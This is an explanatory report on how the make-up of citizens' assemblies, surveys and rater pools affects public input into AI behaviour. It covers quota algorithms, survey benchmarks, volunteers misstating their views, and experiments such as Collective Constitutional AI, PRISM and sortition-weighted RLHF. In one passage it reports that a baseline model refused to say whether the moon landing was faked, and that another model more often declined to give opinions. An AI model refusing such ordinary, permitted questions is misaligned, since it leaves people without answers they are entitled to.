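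The published counts of party and concern allow an estimate of how self-selection would skew a sample. If the 1,151 people were the whole public, and very concerned people were twice as likely to volunteer as everyone else, very concerned people would make up 55 percent of the volunteers instead of 38 percent. Party quotas would lower their share only to 53 percent, because they would still be overrepresented among each party's volunteers. Quotas for concern would bring their share back to 38 percent.

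Suppose instead that volunteering depended only on party, and that Conservative and Reform supporters were half as likely to volunteer as others. People very concerned about the climate would then make up 41 percent of volunteers, and party quotas would bring that down to the correct 38 percent. So whether party is a good enough proxy depends on why people volunteer. A climate assembly seems more likely to attract people because of their views on the climate than because of their party.

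### Does the mix of members change the recommendations?

There is very little direct evidence of how the choice of members affects an assembly's recommendations. Each assembly usually produces one set of recommendations, and nobody knows what a differently chosen group would have recommended after hearing the same speakers. For example, the Brexit assembly's surplus of members with permissive views on immigration may have influenced its conclusions, but the organisers couldn't measure that influence without a second assembly.

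A proper test would recruit a large pool that resembles the public, divide it at random into assemblies, and use quotas for attitudes in only some of them. It would need many assemblies, because groups chosen the same way can still reach different conclusions. Suppose support for a proposal typically varies by 10 points between such groups, and attitude quotas change it by 8 points on average. Researchers would then need about 25 assemblies with attitude quotas and 25 without to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect. Spada and Peixoto know of no one who has combined even a few independent assemblies drawn from one large representative sample.

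There also appears to be no published comparison showing that different quotas led an assembly on AI to different recommendations, so the case for matching members on attitudes rests on the indirect evidence from climate change, Brexit and surveys.

That evidence suggests asking volunteers about AI directly. Party was at least a weak proxy for climate concern, but it is hardly a proxy for concern about AI in the United States, where Pew Research Center found Republicans and Democrats about equally concerned about AI in daily life. If worried people were more likely to volunteer for an assembly on AI, balancing the parties exactly would leave them almost as overrepresented as before. Organisers could use Pew's question as the benchmark, much as the Ipsos MORI question was used for climate change, provided that they asked volunteers in the same words and used recent figures.

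## How many dimensions can be matched at once, and can attitudes be measured reliably?

An organiser who adds concern about AI to the usual list might have seven traits to match: age, gender, education, region, ethnicity, party and concern about AI. If each trait has four categories, the organiser needs 28 quotas, one for each category. But the categories combine into 16,384 (4⁷) types of person, and a panel of 40 can include at most 40 of them. An eighth trait would add only four quotas but quadruple the number of types to 65,536.

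Most organisers therefore set *marginal quotas*, which cover one trait at a time, rather than *combined quotas* for groups such as young rural graduates. They can still set quotas for a few combinations, such as Flanigan and colleagues' example of separate quotas for urban Democrats, rural Democrats, urban Republicans and rural Republicans. De Azevedo and Gölz (2026) write in *Maximally Random Sortition* that covering every combination is generally impossible, because there are so many and nobody knows how common the more complex ones are.

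A panel can meet its quota for each trait and still leave out whole groups of people who share a combination of traits. Suppose half the public is young, half lives in the countryside, half has a degree, and these traits are unrelated. A representative panel of 40 would then have five people from each of the eight combinations.

| Type of person | Proportional share | Places on this panel |
|---|---|---|
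| Young, rural, graduate | 5 | 0 |
| Young, rural, no degree | 5 | 10 |
| Young, urban, graduate | 5 | 10 |
| Young, urban, no degree | 5 | 0 |
| Older, rural, graduate | 5 | 10 |
| Older, rural, no degree | 5 | 0 |
| Older, urban, graduate | 5 | 0 |
| Older, urban, no degree | 5 | 10 |

The panel has 20 young people, 20 rural people and 20 graduates. It also has the right number of people for every pair of traits, such as 10 young rural people, but it has no young rural graduates.

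This distorts the norm only if the combination of traits has an effect of its own. If being young, rural and educated each shifts support for a rule by a fixed amount, the panel's average is still right. But if support among young rural graduates is 40 points higher than their separate traits would predict, leaving them out lowers the average by an eighth of that, or 5 points. Homan and colleagues found some combined effects in judgments of chatbot safety, but in small groups of raters. Marginal quotas are therefore a reasonable default, with a combined quota where there is good evidence that a particular group differs.

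### Choosing a panel under quotas

Many different panels may meet the same quotas, so organisers need a way to choose among them. Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues (2021), in *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens’ assemblies*, developed LEXIMIN, the procedure that Kalayci and colleagues used in their simulated climate panels. In principle, it works as follows:

1. List every panel of the right size that meets all the quotas.
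2. Give each panel a probability, so that the volunteer with the lowest chance of selection has as high a chance as possible. If several lotteries achieve this, prefer the one with the highest second-lowest chance, and so on.
3. Draw one panel using these probabilities.

In a toy example of how added quotas change people's chances of selection, six people volunteer for two places. The public is split evenly by age, worry about AI and education, so the organiser wants one person from each side of every split.

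| Volunteer | Age | Worried about AI? | Degree? | Chance with age quotas | Chance with age and worry quotas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Under 45 | Yes | Yes | 33% | 0% |
| Ben | Under 45 | Yes | Yes | 33% | 0% |
| Cem | Under 45 | No | No | 33% | 100% |
| Dora | 45 or over | Yes | No | 33% | 33% |
| Eli | 45 or over | Yes | No | 33% | 33% |
| Fay | 45 or over | Yes | No | 33% | 33% |

With quotas for age alone, nine panels are possible, and LEXIMIN can give everyone the same chance of selection. If the organiser adds quotas for worry, every panel must include Cem, the only volunteer who isn't worried. Cem is under 45, so the other member must be older, which rules out Ana and Ben. LEXIMIN can't raise their chances above zero, so it maximises the next lowest chance by giving Dora, Eli and Fay equal chances of the remaining place.

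If the organiser also requires one graduate and one person without a degree, no panel is possible. Cem has to serve with Dora, Eli or Fay, and none of the four has a degree. The organiser could still meet the quotas for any two of the three traits.

The toy pool fails because it lacks certain people, and such gaps matter more than the number of quotas. With 1,000 volunteers for 100 places, the number of possible panels has 140 digits. Even if each of 28 quotas ruled out 90% of the remaining panels, the number left would have 112 digits. But a single quota can rule out every panel if too few volunteers fit it.

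No computer could list that many panels, so in practice the program starts with a few. It finds the fairest lottery over those, adds the panel that would improve fairness most, and repeats this until no further panel would help. Flanigan and colleagues compared LEXIMIN with an older method that picked members one at a time while trying to avoid choices that would break a quota later. They used ten real pools of volunteers, four of which appear below.

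| Places | Volunteers | Traits with quotas | Average chance | Lowest chance, older method | Lowest chance, LEXIMIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 70 | 5 | 34.3% | at most 14.9% | 20.0% |
| 44 | 161 | 7 | 27.3% | at most 0.15% | 8.6% |
| 30 | 321 | 8 | 9.3% | at most 0.03% | 4.7% |
| 110 | 1,727 | 7 | 6.4% | at most 0.03% | 2.6% |

Organisers can thus match seven or eight traits while giving every volunteer some chance of selection, although some have less than half the average chance. In another of the ten pools, the organisers had set exact targets that no panel could meet. They had ranked the targets by importance, so the researchers relaxed the least important one just enough to make a panel possible.

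Selection chances can also be unequal because some volunteers are almost certain to be chosen. De Azevedo and Gölz compared four selection methods on 47 real pools and found that, under every method, at least half the pools contained someone who was certain or almost certain to be chosen. Such a volunteer is in Cem's position, and the quota gives a scarce group its place but leaves no choice about who fills it. If the only volunteer who is unworried about AI is an AI salesman, that salesman will represent the unworried group on the panel.

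LEXIMIN can also misrepresent traits that have no quotas, because its lotteries use only a small share of the possible panels, and these may all have the wrong mix on such a trait. To test this, de Azevedo and Gölz removed the quotas for one trait at a time and checked how often the panels still met them. For many traits, LEXIMIN had exactly zero probability of choosing a panel that met the removed quotas, although such panels existed.

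Their alternative, MAXENTROPY, gives every panel that meets the quotas the same probability. This is equivalent to drawing names at random until a draw meets all the quotas, but faster. MAXENTROPY was more likely than LEXIMIN to satisfy the missing quotas, and its panels contained about 11 percent more distinct combinations of traits. But the volunteer least likely to be chosen had an average chance of 3.4 percent, compared with 8.0 percent under LEXIMIN. MAXENTROPY also failed to find a panel within 20 minutes for 8 of 86 real pools, all of which had quotas on at least eight traits.

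### Measuring similarity instead of counting categories

Combined quotas would put a single black woman of 30 with a low income and a married black woman of 35 with a middle income in different groups, although they have a lot in common. Ebadian and Micha (2024), in *Boosting Sortition via Proportional Representation*, use this example to argue for measuring how similar people are overall. They add up the differences between two people, giving each trait a weight:

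distance = weight of age × difference in age + weight of sex × difference in sex + …

For a category such as sex, the difference between two people is 0 if they match and 1 if they don't. For a number such as income, it is the gap between them divided by the largest gap in the population.

The method also needs a distance between a person and a whole panel. Ebadian, Kehne and colleagues, in *Is Sortition Both Representative and Fair?*, use the distance to the person's closest member, second-closest member or a more distant one, depending on how many similar members a person is assumed to want. For example, a 40-year-old woman has an average age gap of 10 years with both a panel aged 40, 40, 20 and 60 and a panel aged 30, 30, 50 and 50. But her second-closest member is her own age on the first panel and 10 years away on the second, so the first panel represents her better by this measure.

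Ebadian and Micha require proportionality for every possible group, including groups nobody has named. On a panel of 40, a tenth of the population is entitled to four places. The panel fails the test if that tenth could pick four people who would represent every one of them better than the panel does. Some populations have no panel that passes, so they designed a procedure that comes close. In outline, it draws a growing circle around each person until some circle contains a fortieth of the population, reserves one place for the people inside, and fills it by lot. Everyone has the same chance of selection, and no group could fill the number of places it is entitled to with people who would cut every member's distance from their representatives to less than a sixth of what it is under the panel.

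In American census data with five traits, one combination of traits covered about 8.3 percent of the population, enough for three of 40 places. A simple lottery gave this group fewer than three places in 36 of 100 tests, while the new procedure always gave it at least three. In British survey data with about 250 traits, no group of people who shared every trait was that large, and the simple lottery did much better than it had on the census data.

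An organiser using these methods still has to choose which traits to match and how much weight to give each. Ebadian and Micha assigned the weights at random. The conjoint experiments by Kalayci and colleagues suggest that party should count about three times as much as gender if the aim is for people to feel represented, but different weights might be better if the aim is accuracy.

The methods also assume that people with similar traits can represent one another. This is doubtful for demographic traits, because people who share them often disagree. A distance based on attitudes would probably work better, but it requires measuring those attitudes. Both papers assume that everyone agrees to serve. Ebadian and Micha suggest turning their circles into quotas that organisers could apply to volunteers, but that would bring back the problem of scarce people.

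### Where the benchmark comes from

Census offices record nearly everyone's age and sex, but benchmarks for attitudes come from surveys, which have their own errors. If a random survey of 1,000 people finds that 52 percent are very concerned about something, the true figure probably lies between 49 and 55 percent. On a panel of 110, the gap between those two figures is about seven people.

Survey bias can be much larger. The 14-point gap in climate concern between the Ipsos MORI poll and the online survey by Kalayci and colleagues would amount to about 15 places, though some of the gap may reflect the years between the two surveys. An organiser who used the wrong figure as a benchmark would repeat its error in every panel.

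By the error formula for two groups, a quota based on an imperfect benchmark still reduces bias whenever the benchmark is closer to the truth than the volunteers are. Suppose half the public worries about AI, but 70 percent of volunteers do. A benchmark of 55 percent would reduce the surplus of worriers from 20 points to 5. If worriers and others differed by 25 points on a rule, the error would fall from 5 points to 1.25. But if 53 percent of volunteers were worried and the benchmark was 60 percent, the quota would increase the surplus from 3 points to 10.

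Individual answers are also less reliable for attitudes than for age. Suppose half the public is worried, compared with 70 percent of the volunteers. Suppose also that one in ten worried people and one in ten unworried people tick the wrong box, both in the benchmark survey and on the application form. The survey will still correctly show that half the public is worried, because the mistakes cancel out. But about a fifth of the volunteers who say they aren't worried will in fact be worried, because worried people are so common in the pool. A panel split equally between people who say they are worried and people who say they aren't will then be 58 percent worried. The quota removes only 12 points of the 20-point surplus, whereas it would remove all 20 if everyone answered accurately.

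Besides using recent figures and identical wording, organisers can set a range instead of an exact target. In the climate example by Flanigan and colleagues, an exact share would be 18 places, but the quota is 16 to 20. This allows for an error of two points in either direction and lets more possible panels meet the quota.

### Lying to get a place

Volunteers may also misstate their views on purpose, and organisers can't check a belief the way they can check an address. *Manipulation-Robust Selection of Citizens' Assemblies* (Flanigan, Liang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a ten-person climate panel. A fifth of the public is less concerned about climate change, so the panel reserves two places for them and eight for everyone else. Of 100 volunteers, only 4 are less concerned. A concerned volunteer who answers honestly competes with 95 others for eight places and has about an 8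 percent chance of being selected. By claiming to be less concerned, that volunteer would compete with four others for two places and have a 40 percent chance.

The lie also harms the panel, because it may give a concerned person a place meant for someone who isn't concerned. If four concerned volunteers lied this way, they would on average take one of the two places.

No selection method can fully remove this incentive. If a group rarely volunteers, its members need a higher chance of selection than others for the panel to match the public, and anyone who claims to belong to the group gets that higher chance too. But lying helps more under some methods than others. LEXIMIN raises the lowest chances without regard to how high the others become, so in the worst case a single lie can raise a volunteer's chance from zero to certainty. In tests on eight real pools, the simple strategy of claiming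 the scarcest category of every trait remained very effective against LEXIMIN, even when the researchers multiplied the number of volunteers.

The opposite approach keeps the highest chance as low as possible, which limits what a liar can gain. But it often leaves other volunteers with no chance at all. Baharav and Flanigan (2024), in *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition*, combine the two aims in a method called Goldilocks, which chooses the lottery with the lowest score on this formula:

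score = highest chance ÷ average chance + average chance ÷ lowest chance

Suppose the average chance is 10 percent. A lottery with chances between 6 and 100 percent scores 10 + 1.7, or 11.7, while one with chances between 5 and 40 percent scores 4 + 2, or 6. LEXIMIN would choose the first because its lowest chance is higher. Goldilocks would choose the second because its score is lower. Compared with the first, the second reduces the lowest chance by one percentage point and the highest by 60.

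In seven of nine real pools, Goldilocks kept volunteers' lowest and highest chances of being selected each within 10 percent of the best possible value. Under LEXIMIN, the highest chance was up to 3.5 times as high as necessary. Baharav and Flanigan also proved limits on how much volunteers can gain under Goldilocks by lying about their traits, but the proof requires every combination of traits in the pool to have more volunteers than the panel has places. Pools with quotas on seven traits will hardly ever meet that condition, so the results from real pools are the better guide.

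Organisers can also recruit more volunteers, which reduces the gain from lying if the selection method prevents any volunteer from having a very high chance of selection. Flanigan and colleagues also suggest dropping the quotas for traits with strong self-selection, but those are the traits for which quotas correct the most bias. For example, dropping the quota for climate concern would stop people from lying about it, but would also bring back the surplus of concerned members.

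Both papers simulate lying, so they show how much a liar could gain but not how many volunteers lie. A liar also has to guess which answer is scarce among volunteers, which is easy for climate change but harder for AI, where both enthusiasts and worried people might volunteer. Organisers can make guessing harder by mixing attitude questions with others and asking them before explaining how they will select people. If a survey firm recorded someone's vote or views before anyone planned the assembly, organisers can use that record instead.

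### Attitudes that change, and quotas that decide

Members' attitudes, unlike their ages, often change during an assembly, as they did in Climate Assembly UK, so a sample matched on attitudes may not stay matched. The usual argument for matching attitudes anyway is that members should start with a mix of views like the public's and then be free to change their minds as they hear the evidence.

This reply works less well when the quota concerns the question the assembly has to decide. Suppose an assembly of 40 has to recommend whether a chatbot may give its opinion on abortion. If a poll finds 52 percent of the public against allowing this, a proportional quota gives opponents 21 places and supporters 19. If another poll finds 48 percent against, supporters start with the majority. If few members change their minds, the organiser's choice of poll could then decide the outcome.

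However, an assembly without such a quota also starts with a majority, which depends on who volunteered. The organisers of the Brexit assembly avoided this by setting quotas for how members had voted in the referendum. A high threshold for adopting recommendations also makes the opening majority less important. If a proposal needs 80 percent support in an assembly of 40, a majority of 21 must persuade 11 others to pass it. If the quota allows between 18 and 22 opponents, the lottery determines which side starts with more members. Flanigan and colleagues suggest a version of this in which the number may vary from panel to panel, as long as it is right on average.

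The objection is decisive for a survey without deliberation. Suppose a poll finds that 52 percent of people oppose letting the chatbot give its opinion. If a company weights its 1,000 participants to match that figure, its own survey will also show 52 percent opposed, whoever took part.

Surveys and assemblies can avoid this by matching on a related attitude, such as general concern about AI, and leaving the question itself open. Matching on a more closely related attitude corrects more of the self-selection but also settles more of the answer in advance. Concern about AI seems a sensible compromise for rules about chatbots, because it probably affects who volunteers, but people who are equally concerned can still disagree about what a chatbot should say on abortion.

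## How much do norms and trained models change when the group changes?

The largest projects that have asked the public about AI behaviour did not set quotas for concern about AI or for political views. For Collective Constitutional AI, Huang and colleagues matched their American participants only on demographic traits. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had 1,500 people born in 75 countries talk to 21 language models and rate the replies. They matched the British and American participants to census figures, and elsewhere aimed for similar numbers from each world region.

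OpenAI describes a wide spread of ages, races and education levels among its 2025 survey participants, but mentions no population targets. About a third of the participants lived in the United States. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) used further answers from the same people and tested the results partly on a new group. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India for Meta's Community Alignment project.

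| Project | Participants | Matched on | Some traits left free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI | 1,002 in the US | Age, gender, income, geography | Race, politics, concern about AI |
| PRISM, British and American samples | Part of the 1,500 | Age, ethnicity, gender | Education, religion, politics |
| OpenAI's 2025 survey | About 1,000 in 19 countries | No targets reported | All |
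| CoVal, new group | 297 in 31 countries | No targets reported | All |
| Community Alignment survey | 15,000 in 5 countries | Age, gender, education, region, and race in the US | Politics, concern about AI |

The PLURAL and Re3Culture datasets also relied mainly on demographic traits within each country, but Klingefjord and colleagues matched the Americans in their moral graph experiment on politics too.

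Huang and colleagues also excluded anyone who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with family or friends, because such people had given poor data in a pilot. They assumed this would not bias the sample much, since 58 percent of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT by March 2023. But that leaves a large minority of adults whom the filter could have excluded, and they may well want different things from AI.

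### Bringing attitudes in after recruitment

Collective Constitutional AI took attitudes into account only when the researchers combined the votes. Participants used Polis, a website where people write short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on one another's. They cast 38,252 votes and submitted 1,127 statements, of which the researchers kept 275 after removing duplicates, nonsense and irrelevant suggestions.

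Polis places people on a two-dimensional map so that those who voted alike are close together, then divides the map into clusters. Here it found two opinion groups, one nearly twice as large as the other. It grouped people only by their votes, so people of any age or income could be in either group.

The researchers then scored each statement by its *group-aware consensus*, which for two groups is:

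group-aware consensus = share of group A that agrees × share of group B that agrees

Suppose 86 percent of each group agree with a rule. Its score is 0.86 × 0.86, or 0.74. If 97 percent of the larger group and 66 percent of the smaller one agree with a second rule, overall support is still about 86 percent, but the score is only 0.64. The effective cut-off was 0.723, so the researchers would have adopted the first rule and rejected the second.

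The score doesn't depend on how large the groups are. If the two groups had been equally large, overall support for the second rule would have fallen to 81.5 percent, but its score would still have been 0.64. A company can therefore limit the effect of having too many people from one opinion group without knowing how common that group is in the population, which it would need to know to set quotas for attitudes.

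However, Polis can only find groups among the people who took part. If 20 of the 1,000 participants share an unusual outlook, Polis will probably put them in a larger cluster. The volunteers in a cluster may also differ from people with similar views who did not take part. The result also no longer estimates what the public thinks, because a group in which less than 72.3 percent agree can block a rule even if it is popular with everyone else.

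The number of clusters also affects which rules pass. With two equally supportive clusters, a rule needs about 85 percent agreement in each to pass, but with three it would need about 90 percent. The same votes could therefore produce a different constitution if the software divided people differently.

Participants agreed about most statements. For the typical statement, the shares who agreed and disagreed were 75 percentage points apart, so no plausible change in the sample would have reversed the majority. The selection of statements for the public's constitution was more sensitive to the sample. The researchers set the cut-off so that this constitution would contain 95 distinct ideas, as many as Anthropic's own. The cut-off was therefore close to the median score of 0.70, where small changes in agreement could decide which statements were included. For instance, a fall from 85 to 84 percent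 agreement in both groups lowers a score from 0.723 to 0.706.

### The public's rules and the developer's

Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public's constitution and another on the constitution Anthropic used for its Claude models. They kept everything else the same, including the other training data, the number of training steps and the random seeds.

About half the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped. The public's constitution put more emphasis than Anthropic's on impartiality and on being easy to understand and accessible to disabled people. It also more often described what a chatbot should do rather than what it should avoid.

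The two models scored about the same on tests of knowledge and mathematics, and people who chatted with both found them about equally helpful. The public's model showed less bias in all nine categories of a test that checks whether a model falls back on stereotypes when a question gives too little information. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer.

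A model can follow rules the public wrote and still give answers less like the public's. On questions from opinion polls, the public's model matched the answers of every political group, from very conservative to very liberal, 2 to 3 percentage points less well. Huang and colleagues think this is because the model more often declined to give an opinion.

The comparison shows that changing the constitution changes the model, but it doesn't show how much the composition of the sample matters. The two constitutions differed in their writers, their writing process and their sources. Anthropic's staff, for example, borrowed from the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights. To isolate composition, the researchers would have needed a second sample, with a different mix of people, to write rules on Polis in the same way. That sample might have produced similar rules, since the STELA focus groups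 also asked for impartiality far more often than developers did.

### How much people's wishes differ

PRISM's participants also described in their own words how an AI should behave. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) sorted the 1,500 answers into categories. Truthfulness came up in 49 percent of the answers. The next most common wishes were friendliness and support (23 percent), usefulness (22), politeness (22) and safety (21).

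They then estimated how the wishes varied with people's traits. The table shows some of the clearer differences, and the error the formula gives for a sample with 20 percentage points too many people from the group.

| Group | Wish | Difference from the comparison group | Error from a 20-point surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | Friendliness and support | −12.5 points | −2.5 points |
| Men | Politeness | −5.6 points | −1.1 points |
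| People with a graduate or professional degree | Truthfulness | +10.7 points | +2.1 points |
| People with a graduate or professional degree | Politeness | −11.2 points | −2.2 points |
| Latin Americans | Truthfulness | −13.3 points | −2.7 points |
| People from Germanic Europe | Caution, such as admitting uncertainty | +21.4 points | +4.3 points |

Truthfulness would still rank first despite these errors, but the next four wishes are so close that having too many men or graduates in the sample could easily reorder them. The estimates are also rough. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale call the analysis exploratory, and two people who sorted the same answers agreed only moderately. People also mention what comes to mind first, so someone who didn't ask for politeness may still want it.

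The group's composition probably matters more for the wishes people disagreed about. Of those who mentioned whether an AI should seem human, 57 percent wanted it to and 33 percent did not. Of those who mentioned guardrails, 65 percent wanted them and 23 percent objected. Men were about 26 points less likely to favour guardrails when the answers were coded one way, but the difference was not clear when they were coded another way.

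Even participants who agreed that the AI should be truthful wanted different things from it. Some wanted it to cite experts, while others wanted it to state unpopular views that they thought political correctness suppressed. Almost any sample would give much the same answer if asked only whether chatbots should be truthful, but the rules for putting that answer into practice would still depend on whom the company asked.

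OpenAI found a similar pattern when it compared its participants' rankings of replies with those of a model that applied the Model Spec. The two sets of rankings agreed about 80 percent of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. People in different parties and countries also disagree about several of these topics, so a different sample would probably have changed the results most on those topics.

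A different sample would not necessarily have changed the Model Spec, because OpenAI reviewed each proposal internally. It adopted some, postponed others and rejected others on principle or because they were not feasible. It did not ask participants whether the final proposals reflected what they meant. OpenAI writes in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it is investing in collective alignment as a form of public feedback, so it will probably face these choices again.

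### Do one crowd's criteria work for another?

In the same OpenAI survey, participants also rated and wrote criteria for a good reply to each request. When a manager asked how to avoid hiring women without being sued, for example, participants wanted the chatbot to warn about the legal risks and challenge the stereotype behind the question. Hitzig and colleagues reduced the criteria to at most four compatible ones per request and used them to score new replies.

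Then 685 of the original participants and the 297 new ones ranked the new replies. Both groups preferred the higher-scoring reply a little over 60 percent of the time, so the criteria predicted the new participants' choices about as well as they predicted those of the people who had helped write the criteria.

This is mild evidence that the exact group doesn't matter much. But the new participants had also chosen to take part, and nobody had selected them for having different views. The criteria also predicted only slightly more than 60 percent of choices, so groups could still disagree considerably. Hitzig and colleagues warn that different populations would produce different criteria, but they did not test this by having two populations write criteria for the same requests.

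Chance also affects who judges each request. On average, only about 17 people judged each one, so a group that made up a tenth of the participants would have no judges on about one request in six. In one request, a parent wanted help talking to a child about the family's beliefs on being gay. The final criteria included affirming that same-sex relationships are as legitimate as heterosexual ones. Views on sexuality vary a great deal between countries, so other judges from the same pool might have left this criterion out.

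### Letting different groups choose the model

Kirk and colleagues tested how the choice of people affects a decision. They imagined a small group picking the one of the 21 models that its members rated highest on average, for everyone to use. They then measured how well that model suited the population by people's average rating of it and how often they had preferred it to the other models they saw.

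They repeatedly drew groups of 10, 20, 50 and 100 people from the representative American sample, and groups of 100 of only men, only white people or only people aged 45 and over. They did the same for Britain. The ratings and the decision rule stayed the same.

Smaller groups were more likely to pick a model that suited the population less well. In the American data, groups of 100 men made worse choices for the population than mixed groups of 100. Groups of 100 white people seemed to make slightly better choices for the population as a whole than mixed groups did, but worse choices for people who were not white. A company that looked only at the population's average satisfaction would have missed the worse outcome for people who were not white.

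No single model would have been most people's favourite. Even the most popular model in the American sample had a 45 percent chance of being someone's favourite among the four they saw, compared with 25 percent if people had chosen at random. A representative sample can find the least bad single model, but people will still disagree about which model is best.

The models' ranking also varied by region. One small Llama model ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia than it did overall, and a small Mistral model ranked seven places higher among those in Africa. Some of this variation is probably chance, because even random groups of 100 participants often disagreed about the order of the top ten. Participants also chose their own topics, so a model could do badly in a region because people there asked about things it handled poorly.

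### Training on a matched panel

Raters can also influence a model through training. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) tested whether a demographically matched set of raters produces a better-aligned model. They drew a panel of 145 raters from PRISM using LEXIMIN, the lottery method that organisers use for citizens' assemblies. The panel had to match American adults on age, gender, ethnicity, religion, education, employment and marital status, to within 10 percent of each target share.

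They trained four versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The first used only the panel's ratings. The second used everyone's ratings, with each rater weighted by their chance of being drawn for the panel. The third used everyone's ratings without weights, and the fourth used ratings from the census-matched American sample that came with PRISM. They trained each version with *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which makes the reply a rater preferred more probable and the rejected reply less so.

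The comparison used the 75 rules from Collective Constitutional AI as its statement of what the public wants. GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each rule, 3,000 in all, and ranked the models' answers to each question five times by how well they followed the rule. A model's score in the table is the average number of the other four models it beat.

| Training data | Raters | Comparisons between replies | Score (0 to 4) |
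|---|---|---|---|
| Matched panel | 145 | 5,737 | 2.46 |
| PRISM's American sample | 230 | 9,541 | 2.12 |
| All raters, weighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2.01 |
| All raters, unweighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 1.93 |
| No training on ratings | none | none | 1.49 |

The order was the same under six ways of combining the rankings (Borda, Copeland, Kemeny–Young, Bradley–Terry, Plackett–Luce and Mallows), but all six used the same rankings by the same judge. The order was also the same for Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters. The advantage of weighted over unweighted training grew with model size, from 0.04 to 0.05 to 0.08 points. The panel's advantage over unweighted training was 0.49, 0.56 and 0.53 points, so it did not grow steadily with size.

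In direct comparisons of the 8B models, the panel's model beat the unweighted one 61.8 percent of the time, while the weighted model beat the unweighted one only 52.0 percent of the time. This is puzzling because Sana and colleagues prove that the weights and the lottery apply the same correction on average. Over many panels, someone with a 20 percent chance of being chosen would join one panel in five, so their ratings would count a fifth as much as those of someone who was always chosen.

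Most of the panel's advantage therefore probably comes from something other than the demographic mix it was designed to have. The researchers drew only one panel, which may have contained unusually helpful raters by chance. Their confidence intervals don't account for this, because the intervals reflect variation between the judge's rankings, not between panels. The panel's model also went through its small set of comparisons about 20 times, while the unweighted model went through the full set twice. Sana and colleagues retrained the panel's model with fewer steps and got the same order, but the retrained model still went through each comparison 12 or 13 times.

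A panel of 145 people drawn at random, without quotas, would have helped to separate these explanations, but the experiment didn't include one. The weighted version also gave less influence to people who had supplied many comparisons, while the unweighted version counted every comparison equally, so even the small advantage of weighting is not purely demographic.

Although the panel resembled Americans, only 56 of its 145 members were in PRISM's American group, and 27 were in the British one. It still did better than PRISM's American sample, which would be surprising if the main benefit came from representing Americans.

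The experiment also can't show that demographic traits are the right ones to match, because the 75 rules used to evaluate the models came from a panel that Huang and colleagues had matched on those traits. A panel matched on politics might have written different rules, and a model trained on politically matched ratings might have followed those rules better. Huang and colleagues had also kept only rules that both opinion groups supported, so the test left out many of the questions on which the choice of raters would matter most.

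### When the replies are too alike

A company can also recruit a perfectly matched sample and still fail to learn how its members differ, because people can only choose among the replies they see. Zhang and colleagues give the example of someone who tells a chatbot they are struggling with a loss. Some people would prefer a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If all the replies are secular, everyone has to choose between them for other reasons, such as length or tone.

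To see how common this is, the researchers showed people in the five countries replies to everyday requests. They had written or edited the replies to express values that were traditional or secular, and focused on security or on self-expression, the two main dimensions of variation in the World Values Survey. Participants' choices varied widely in every country. But when 21 language models answered the same requests in English, nearly all leaned towards secular and self-expressive values, which matched only 41 percent of people's preferences.

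Companies usually produce the replies for such comparisons by sampling a model several times. On average, only 15 percent of the sets of four replies produced this way included a traditional reply, and 30 percent included one focused on security. When the researchers instead asked a model to write four replies at once "that represent diverse values", the shares rose to 60 and 53 percent.

A hypothetical example shows how the variety of replies affects the error from a poorly matched sample. Suppose religious people choose a traditional reply 60 percentage points more often than other people when one is available. If 15 percent of the sets include one, the difference over all sets is 9 points, and a sample with 20 points too few religious people will understate support for traditional replies by 1.8 points. If 60 percent of the sets include one, the difference is 36 points and the error is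 7.2 points. The sample seems to matter less with the more uniform replies only because the company no longer measures most of the disagreement.

PRISM has the same problem, although its replies came from 21 models. Zhang and colleagues used PRISM's replies to train models towards each of the four kinds of values, and all four training methods they tried worked poorly. The methods worked much better with replies that a single model had written to differ from one another. Sana and colleagues also trained on PRISM's replies, so their experiment may have understated how much the choice of raters can matter.

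### Asking some people more often

Companies can save money by having a model guess most people's preferences and asking people only about some of them. The choice of whom to ask then affects whose preferences the guesses distort. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, propose a way to divide a fixed number of questions between people. For each possible question, they estimate its value roughly as:

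value = expected reduction in error × priority of the person's group × extra weight if the model currently guesses that person's preferences badly

The company chooses the priorities and how quickly the extra weight rises. In one of the researchers' settings, members of a priority group count double. If the model's guesses score 0.7 out of 1 for one person and 0.9 for another, an equally useful question is worth about 2.5 times as much when put to the first person. The method asks the most valuable question, updates that person's score and repeats.

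Ding and colleagues prove that a company that considers only average accuracy can leave a group badly represented even when it could afford to meet every group's needs. In their experiments, the company could buy true answers for 20 percent of the comparisons. With extra weight for the priority group and for people whose answers were poorly guessed, buying these answers closed 75 to 86 percent of the gap in preference prediction between a model trained only on guesses and one trained only on true answers.

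The people in these training experiments were simulated, and the researchers chose the priority group at random. The results therefore suggest how to divide questions once a company has decided which groups to prioritize, but not how to choose those groups. The method also doesn't correct for self-selection, because it can't allocate questions to people who never joined the pool.

### Changing the mix itself

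Ali and colleagues, who found lower toxicity in models trained on women's ratings than in those trained on men's, also compared models trained on ratings from different political and racial groups. These two experiments come closer to isolating the effect of composition because they used an equal number of ratings from each group. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 5.0 percentage points higher for emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives' ratings, and models trained on White people's ratings scored 4.7 points higher than models trained on Black people's.

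These differences compare training on one group alone with training on the other alone. If the effect is proportional, a sample with 20 percentage points too many liberals would change emotional awareness by only about 1 point. The figures also can't show whether politics matters more than gender, because the researchers measured toxicity for one and emotional awareness for the other. Because each person rated only five replies, the groups didn't rate exactly the same ones.

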